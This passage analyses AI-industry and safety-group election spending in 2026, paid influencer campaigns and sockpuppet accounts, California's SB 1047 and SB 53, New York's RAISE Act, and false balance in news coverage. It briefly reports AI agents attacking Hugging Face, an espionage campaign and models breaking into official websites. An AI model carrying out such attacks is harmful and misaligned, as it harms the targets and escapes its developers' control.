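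The group also announces larger sums than its main committee reports. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). By spring the group claimed more than $140 million for the whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The main committee had received about $76 million by 14 October. Some of the difference may have gone directly to affiliated groups, and some may have been promised but not yet paid. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

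The Intercept, an investigative news site, also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's findings and adds that a watchdog group alleges a breach of the disclosure rules. When a committee pays a new company that then pays somebody else, the public can't see who finally received the money. The FEC or a court would have to decide whether the payments broke the law. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

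### Build American AI

Build American AI is the network's non-profit. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reports that the group's organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026, and that the group does not have to disclose where the money comes from. Vlasto and Moffatt said they would "expose and challenge the misinformation" spread by "ideological groups".

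In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that an agency called SM4 was offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, to promote Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, reprints parts of her article. One suggested script had the speaker say that if China wins, it could get "personal data from me and my kids". Two influencers who had praised American AI in April labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say who was paying.

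Lorenz had strong evidence for the offer. SM4 had invited her to take part, other influencers confirmed the details, and she quotes the sample script and a briefing document, which describes a plan to move beyond "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" accounts to political commentators and business leaders. Her evidence that the campaign aimed to shift public debate subtly was an account from a member of SM4's staff. The Tech Oversight Project makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI and Palantir fund the network. The donors on record, Brockman and Lonsdale, gave as individuals, and OpenAI denies giving anything.

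The script itself contains a risk claim, a forecast of harm if China overtakes the United States. Casado has argued that AI policy should rest on evidence instead of "existential angst", yet a group tied to a super PAC that his firm finances paid people to repeat this frightening forecast without evidence. The forecast could still be right, but viewers who don't know about the payment will trust the speaker too much.

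Tyler Johnston, who later studied the September backlash, reported the week before Lorenz's article that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used invented AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. According to Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to the group, Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. The group thus conceded that someone working for the network used the platform, and denied only that its leaders knew. Outsiders can't check that denial without the contracts and messages.

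Lorenz and Johnston then investigated two accounts on X that appeared to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "Jonathan Doomer" posed as a man who had quit his job to warn the public. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* reports that the first account appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in July 2025. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day in October, about when the group began campaigning in public.

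The matching dates are circumstantial evidence that one person ran both accounts. They are weaker evidence of who employed that person, which only payments, contracts or login records could settle. The article's title calls the accounts the super PAC's own, but its opening sentence more cautiously says that the super PAC "is linked to" them.

The account posing as a safety campaigner could have done the more serious damage. Two weeks before somebody attacked Sam Altman's property, one of its posts showed an assault rifle beside the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC have blamed such language for attacks on him. Anyone collecting posts to show that safety campaigners encourage violence might have included one from this account.

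### OpenAI's denials

OpenAI told WIRED that it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them no funding or other support. In June 2026 it added that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company does not direct the super PAC and cannot see into its operations.

Obsolete gives reasons not to take this at face value. Brockman told WIRED that his donations served OpenAI's mission. The Wall Street Journal reported that he and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policy. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group, though he says he has no part in its daily decisions and has not advised it since the launch. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer journalist, and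 OpenAI again denied being one.

This evidence supports a close connection at the start and a continuing one through Brockman's money. It does not show that OpenAI chose any target or approved the influencer campaign. Leamer's message is the most direct evidence that OpenAI itself paid, but he could have meant Brockman. Build American AI could settle this by publishing a list of its donors.

Congressional staff may not care about the difference between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says they routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If they believe OpenAI holds those positions, Brockman's money gives the company influence whether or not it asked for any. The association could also hurt the company by tying it to positions it rejects, which may be why it has denied the connection so often.

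### The groups that want more regulation

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The two groups have almost the same structure. Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, supports one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a third that works with both parties. Public First wants more transparency from AI companies and rules against the largest risks, and it opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

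Anthropic gave the non-profit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used "to influence the election of any candidate" for federal, state or local office. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the gifts can still make election spending easier. Koltai found that Public First Action had sent about $24 million to its three super PACs. If it wanted to spend that amount on elections and $20 million on public education, one of Anthropic's gifts could pay for the education without breaking the condition, leaving every other donor's money free for elections.

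Most of Public First Action's donors other than Anthropic are unknown. The non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from donors the group does not have to name. Objections to the secret donors behind Build American AI apply to these donors too.

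People at Anthropic also paid for election work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. By the standard that critics apply to OpenAI, Anthropic has the closer tie to election spending, because both the company and its chief executive gave money, though Anthropic announced its gifts itself.

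A separate set of groups, which Gage (2026) calls AI populists in *The AI factions*, cares less about catastrophe than about who controls the technology. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic", although its own funders include AI workers, along with teachers' unions and the professors' association AAUP. Democratic donors support Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

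The influencer deals and false accounts on record concern the industry side. This is a reason to trust Build American AI less, but not to assume that the other side has done nothing similar. Johnston's organisation exists to watch AI companies, and the lack of such stories about Public First is weak evidence unless someone has examined its contracts as closely.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

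Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates, and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. American Mission, funded by the same source, promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, where the Republican arm backed Carlos De La Cruz and the Democratic arm backed Colin Allred.

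Both committees probably avoid mentioning AI because they exist to elect particular people, and voters in most districts care more about other things. The donor doesn't need the public to change its mind about AI as long as the winner remembers who helped. AI is unpopular with voters of both parties, so an industry group would lose votes by reminding them who was paying, but that doesn't explain why Public First avoids the subject, since its position is the more popular one. Lehane had seen this approach work in 2022, when he organised a crypto super PAC whose attacks never mentioned crypto, according to Obsolete.

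Some groups argued about AI openly. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that backs Republicans, bought an advertisement in Kansas that promoted the technology but warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The candidate it backed lost. Usually, though, voters saw advertisements that named their sponsor but didn't mention AI, or influencer videos about AI that didn't disclose who had paid for them, and neither helped people weigh the evidence about risk.

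### What the groups spent

The published totals for 2026 differ because they count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) has the best documented figures for the primaries, based on FEC records. Gage's total for the whole election comes from Transformer's tracker, which counts what committees report spending for or against candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker.

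| What the figure covers | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Public First, primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge, 29 October |
| Part of that spent on Alex Bores's race | $21.3 million | Sledge, 29 October |
| All AI-focused super PACs | $72.3 million | Gage, 6 November |
| Industry side of that total | $27.9 million | Gage, 6 November |
| Groups wanting more regulation | $44.4 million | Gage, 6 November |
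| AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million | Stan, 5 November |
| Public First, by its own count | over $63 million | NDTV Profit, November |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | NDTV Profit, November |

By Gage's count, groups that wanted more regulation spent about 1.6 times as much as the industry side. Without the populists, the last two rows give a ratio of about 1.2. These broader totals may include state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries alone at $27.38 million, nearly as much as Gage's total for the industry side. The two figures can't measure the same thing, so the 1.6 is a rough estimate.

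None of the counts cited here show the industry far outspending a few poorly funded campaigners on advertising about candidates. But these counts largely omit issue advertising by the non-profits, and outsiders cannot tell which side spent more on it.

### What the election results can show

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Stan reports that when Bores ran for Congress, the super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Just before the June primary, Piper called Leading the Future a failure, arguing that its attacks had won Bores support. Bores finished second in the primary to Micah Lasher.

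Leading the Future succeeded if its aim was to keep Bores out of Congress, but it gained little if it wanted fewer members who favour AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The result does not show that the $8.1 million caused Bores's defeat, since he might have lost anyway, and he lost despite nearly twice as much spending on his side. Public First Action also took in $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at this kind of spending.

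Both networks could claim success in November. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future supported won (85%), as did 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, makes this point about Fairshake's claim to have won 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's general-election money also went mostly to safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive races Gage lists. The largest sum went to the South Carolina race, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham.

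Those defeats are equally poor evidence that the money failed. All three candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, which is the clearest sign of how much party mattered. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) found that 3% of the general-election spending by SLF PAC, the largest Republican Senate committee, went to the winning side, compared with 100% for WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart. More persuasive advertisements could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

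The populists' record needs the same caution. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, but nine were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is more interesting because the wave can't explain his defeat, but he is only one case.

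Money also follows the state of a race. Committees spend heavily where a candidate is in trouble, as Graham was, which can make advertising look useless or even harmful. They also give to favourites, which makes it look effective. PaidForPolitics's figures contain both patterns. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, yet only 44% of the general-election money backed a winner. Measuring the effect of an advertisement would require comparing similar districts that did and did not receive it, preferably chosen at random. No committee has a reason to leave out half its districts for an experiment.

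Leading the Future may care more about blocking laws than winning seats. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so a group that wants no law needs only enough senators on its side to block one. But it can't count on the candidates it has funded. Donalds supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose, and McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, who advised President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the money.

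He may be right about those who have spoken. Fear is harder to detect in a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores and decided not to write a bill, because that legislator doesn't have to say why.

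## Effects on laws and regulators

Researchers can use a bill's drafts, letters and amendments to examine whether the demand for evidence changed the law, or whether cost, competition with China or party politics explains the result just as well. They cannot count the bills that legislators decided not to write. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, has the fullest record of this kind.

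### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models retrained at a cost of more than $10 million. It required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a poorly supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

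The main duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol with sensitive parts removed.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
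- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Most of these rules regulated process, but the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was substantive, and a demand for strong evidence makes most sense for that ban. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

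The bill also took account of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Three months after the veto, Casado complained that lawmakers did not yet understand the marginal risks of AI, but the bill would have left developers, and later the courts, to judge those risks for each model.

### What opponents said it required

Two weeks before Governor Newsom's deadline to decide on California's AI safety bill, people who followed the debate in the press could not be sure what the bill said. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compared four common claims about the bill with its text.

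One claim against California's SB 1047 was that developers could go to jail. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that a draft made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which can bring up to four years in prison. But perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. Legislators removed the clause in August 2024.

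Opponents also said that the bill would require developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called this virtually impossible. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final version required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to this change, which made the bill somewhat less demanding.

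The claim that the bill covered start-ups was wrong about their legal duties. Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill applied to anyone who retrained a model, whatever the cost, but a company that spent less than $10 million on retraining had no duties. In a letter that CCIA (2024) published, an industry coalition made the more defensible argument that the bill's impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'". Start-ups and academics build on open models that large companies give away, and would lose them if those companies stopped releasing them.

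The best argument against the shutdown duty, which opponents called a kill switch, also concerned open models. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, said the duty would end them, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. The final text required a shutdown only for models under the developer's control. An earlier version had clearly set this limit for copies but not for the original model, so her reading was possible when she made it. Even after the correction, a jury might have found that releasing a dangerous open model was not reasonable care, because people can strip the safeguards from such models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

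### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Senator Wiener on 7 August 2024 that much of the bill set requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also said there was little evidence of mass casualties, citing a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and others. That paper had found existing research insufficient to say how much risk open models add, so the lack of evidence gave her little reason to think the danger was small.

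Her argument about the tools was better supported, since nobody had standardised tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm. But she also wrote that the bill made firms "adhere to" federal guidance that did not exist yet, when it only required them to consider such guidance.

In her letter, Lofgren also argued that the bill would damage California's economy and US competitiveness, and that companies might withhold models from the state, as Meta had done in Europe. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) likewise told Wiener that the bill would weaken America's position as "the global leader in technology". Lofgren's argument about evidence is connected to these economic objections, since a legislator who expects a rule to be expensive will want more proof that it is needed.

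On 15 August she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that the bill concentrated on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglected immediate ones such as deepfakes (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). Legislators had just narrowed the bill considerably, but on 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats still opposed it. The amendments dealt with penalties and new agencies, so they could not satisfy people who objected to the bill's subject. Party loyalty explains little of this opposition, because the bill's author and these opponents were all Democrats.

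Experts were also divided. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation.

### The veto

Newsom asked for a different kind of evidence than Lofgren did. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a forecast based on measured trends, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills that month on "specific, known risks". In practice, he signed laws on harms that had already happened and responded to the forecast one with a study.

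Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was its size threshold, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. The bill's text supports this objection. A state agency could have revised the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum was fixed, so covering a cheaper model would have required a new law. His complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system was misleading, since its duties concerned only critical harm.

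Newsom's objections conflict, as Wiener complained at the time. Covering small models would have made the bill broader, while Newsom's concern for innovation, and for a state that was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, called for a lighter one. It is unclear from the veto message which objection decided the matter. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren preferred federal action and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". This was also a forecast, and two years later Congress had still imposed no rules on the technology, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

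### How Anthropic changed the bill

Anthropic, which believed that AI could be dangerous, reshaped SB 1047 more visibly than any other company. On 23 July 2024 it told an Assembly committee that AI systems would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, but that it did not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). It objected that the state could sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, while researchers were still working out which plans were effective. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy, the first in the industry, as soon as it applied the policy to a product.

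Anthropic proposed that developers publish their own plans and that, before any catastrophe, the state punish them mainly for having no plan or lying about it. If a catastrophe then happened and a defect in the plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic thought this would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". The proposal neatly avoids the argument over proof, but it works badly when the loss is larger than the company could ever pay.

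Legislators accepted much of this. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that backed the bill, the amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and moved its most important work to an existing agency, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and made the quality of the safety plan relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener as saying that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others". Brookings judged that the change to enforcement greatly reduced the bill's protective power.

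On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It said serious misuse in areas such as hacking and biology might be one to three years away. The hacking part of that forecast has held up fairly well, given the GTG-1002 campaign and the attack on Hugging Face, although neither came near the bill's definition of critical harm.

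This episode looks more like a company reducing its own costs under a law it could accept than like regulatory capture. The amendments eased requirements for every large developer, including Anthropic's rivals, and smaller firms were exempt anyway. It is also the clearest case in which an argument about missing evidence, here evidence about which remedies work, changed the wording of a bill.

### The expert report and SB 53

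When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other researchers would help the state prepare a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Li had been one of the bill's best-known critics. The final report appeared in June 2025 under the names of Li, the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

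The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued that good evidence includes experiments, modelling and historical cases as well as damage already done, and it did not tell the state to wait for harm. It said that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. The comparison overstates how reliable AI forecasting is, since the field has no theory as well tested as nuclear physics. But the group that wrote the report included a leading opponent of SB 1047, so its conclusion carries more weight than the same words would from Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor. The report backed no particular bill but recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

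Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. The table compares it with the first bill and with what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| Provision | Anthropic's request, 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with the heavier duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
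| Safety plan | Publish one of the company's own design | Publish one that meets "reasonable care" | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | State may step in if catastrophe is imminent | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Yearly outside audit | Not mentioned | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
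| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | No new liability |

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require anyone to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so nobody has to prove that it is. The evidence argument had the most effect on this omission. The omission fits both the experts' advice and what large companies wanted, so the bill's text alone can't show which of them explains it.

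Newsom had objected above all to regulating models by their size, but a year later he signed a law that does so. Either the objection had mattered less than he said, or he found a size threshold tolerable once the duties attached to it were light. The second position would be reasonable, since a law that requires only documents does less damage if it covers the wrong models.

Anthropic supported SB 53 even though the bill also left out liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that if companies only had to be transparent, they could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than "public disapproval". SB 53 is a little tougher than that, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published rules. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company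 that takes in $500 million a year.

Some of the new information will not be made public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials should therefore know more than they did in 2024, but outsiders who say there is "no evidence" will still be judging only from what has been published.

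OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have given it until 23 July to tell the attorney general, while the 15 days under SB 53 ran to 4 August. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack was reportable under either text, since both make reporting in such a case depend on an increased risk of much greater harm.

### Attempts to override state laws

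While California was writing SB 53, Congress considered federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning a national law that would override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China.

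On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but the margin overstates the opposition to it. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the ban, had agreed with Marsha Blackburn on a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about children's safety and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. After she withdrew from the deal, nearly every senator, including Cruz, voted to remove the ban. Forecasts of catastrophe had little to do with the outcome.

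The proposed ten-year ban is hard to reconcile with evidence-based AI policy, although some people supported both. It would have stayed in force regardless of what researchers discovered in the meantime, and it would have blocked laws against harms that were already well documented.

President Trump, who had cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, then used an executive order against state AI laws. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. Trump again cited the patchwork of state rules and the race with China. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation.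 The Associated Press lists its aims as protecting children, restraining electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI, with no mention of catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with Alex Bores as one of its two main sponsors. As passed, it resembled SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

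Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it. The new version dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It adopted most of the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

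A lack of evidence doesn't explain these changes well. Public evidence of danger grew, if anything, between June and December, because Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November. Hochul presented the law as a common standard with California while the federal government failed to act. Matching California also addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, days after Trump had ordered the Justice Department to look for state laws to challenge. Companies had also lobbied for a lighter bill, and the public record doesn't show how much each of these pressures mattered.

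### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after calling AI risks a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary, leaves room for later regulation, and consists largely of measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump called his approach "self-policing".

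The accord resembles process regulation but has no regulator. The July attack on Hugging Face may have made it harder for the president to do nothing. But if the evidence had persuaded him, the obvious response would have included at least a binding duty to report such attacks. He gave up little for the accord, the companies had already offered some of what it contains, and an election was five weeks away.

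### Congress after the warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a more visible effect in Congress than any published study. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action within three days. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he wrote with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a human-operated kill switch in AI systems. Opponents of SB 1047 had said this idea would ruin open models, but it now had sponsors from both parties. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a special committee on AI.

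Republican leaders did not change their position. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson used the time for a narrow bill on data centres. Not every Democrat was convinced either. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility.

A lack of evidence can't be the whole reason for this inaction. Even if proof of danger convinced every member of Congress, a bill would still have to get through the legislative process. A children's online safety bill with support from both parties has stalled repeatedly, according to ABC News, although it concerns harms that parents can already see. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years, and little followed. Asked about AI, Senator Rick Scott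 pointed out that Congress had not passed a budget.

### "Stop frightening people"

Some officials came to see the warnings themselves as the problem. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian account of an Axios report, says that even lawmakers who favour AI were annoyed with company heads for promising universal prosperity while warning of human extinction. They felt this turned a debate about rules into a moral panic. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of spreading panic, and Senator John Curtis of Utah said he could hardly imagine a group more detached from ordinary Americans than the heads of AI companies.

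The two messages do not conflict, since a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. The complaint also has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. An official who thinks Amodei is wrong could ask him for his evidence, and asking him to be quiet would leave Congress knowing less. But the officials have a reasonable point about conduct. They also complained that Anthropic had been slow to tell the government when its models broke into official websites, which the company denies, and that it had proposed overriding state laws after opposing such overrides. Anthropic replied that it would accept an override only with strong enough national standards.

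Critics also objected to the definition of a catastrophic incident in Anthropic's draft bill, which begins at about 50 deaths. They took it to mean that the company would not consider 49 deaths a catastrophe. California's SB 53 already used a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 uses it to determine which dangers a developer has to plan for and write about, while Anthropic's draft uses it to limit when the government may block a model. Fifty deaths is a modest threshold for requiring paperwork but a very high standard of proof for stopping a release, particularly since the deaths would not yet have happened.

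### The incoming Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Most of these would produce evidence. Only Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence depends on accepting a forecast of disaster. Members had not agreed on what to include in a final bill, whether it should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee.

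The change of party, which did not come from any new finding about AI, makes hearings and votes much more likely. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

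## Effects on news coverage and public opinion

The members who vote on these bills in 2027 will have to defend their votes to people who know about AI risk mainly from the news. Reporters usually cover a dispute by quoting somebody from each side. When nearly all the evidence favours one side, this produces false balance, where both sides get equal space despite the difference in evidence, and readers may conclude that the experts are evenly split. The cigarette companies understood this when they asked publishers for more balanced coverage.

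### Climate coverage from 1988 to 2002

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In the sample, 340 stories dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% reported only the human contribution, and 6% stressed the doubts. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 stressed the human contribution. Equal treatment became common in 1990, as a small group of sceptics became regular sources for reporters.

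Of 367 stories about what to do, 78% gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff also count this as bias, arguing that scientists agreed mandatory action was needed. The blog Inkstain (2008) objects that they confuse what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is fair because the case for a carbon tax depends partly on who would pay it, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. The 53% figure also needs some care. Scientists had not yet clearly detected the human effect in 1990, so an evenly balanced story in 1991 misled readers less than the same story in 2001.

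Counting news stories cannot show what readers came to believe. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) notes that, despite the coverage, surveys had repeatedly found that most Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

### What two opposing quotations do to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect on readers directly. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. It was divided on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled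 workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Koehler also showed some participants, chosen at random, a short comment from one economist on each side and told them how he had picked the comments.

People who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less, and nearly all of the difference was on statements where the economists were almost unanimous. On those statements, these readers were also less likely to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were modest, explaining about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% in the policy answers. But participants saw the exact percentages on the same screen, which newspaper readers rarely do.

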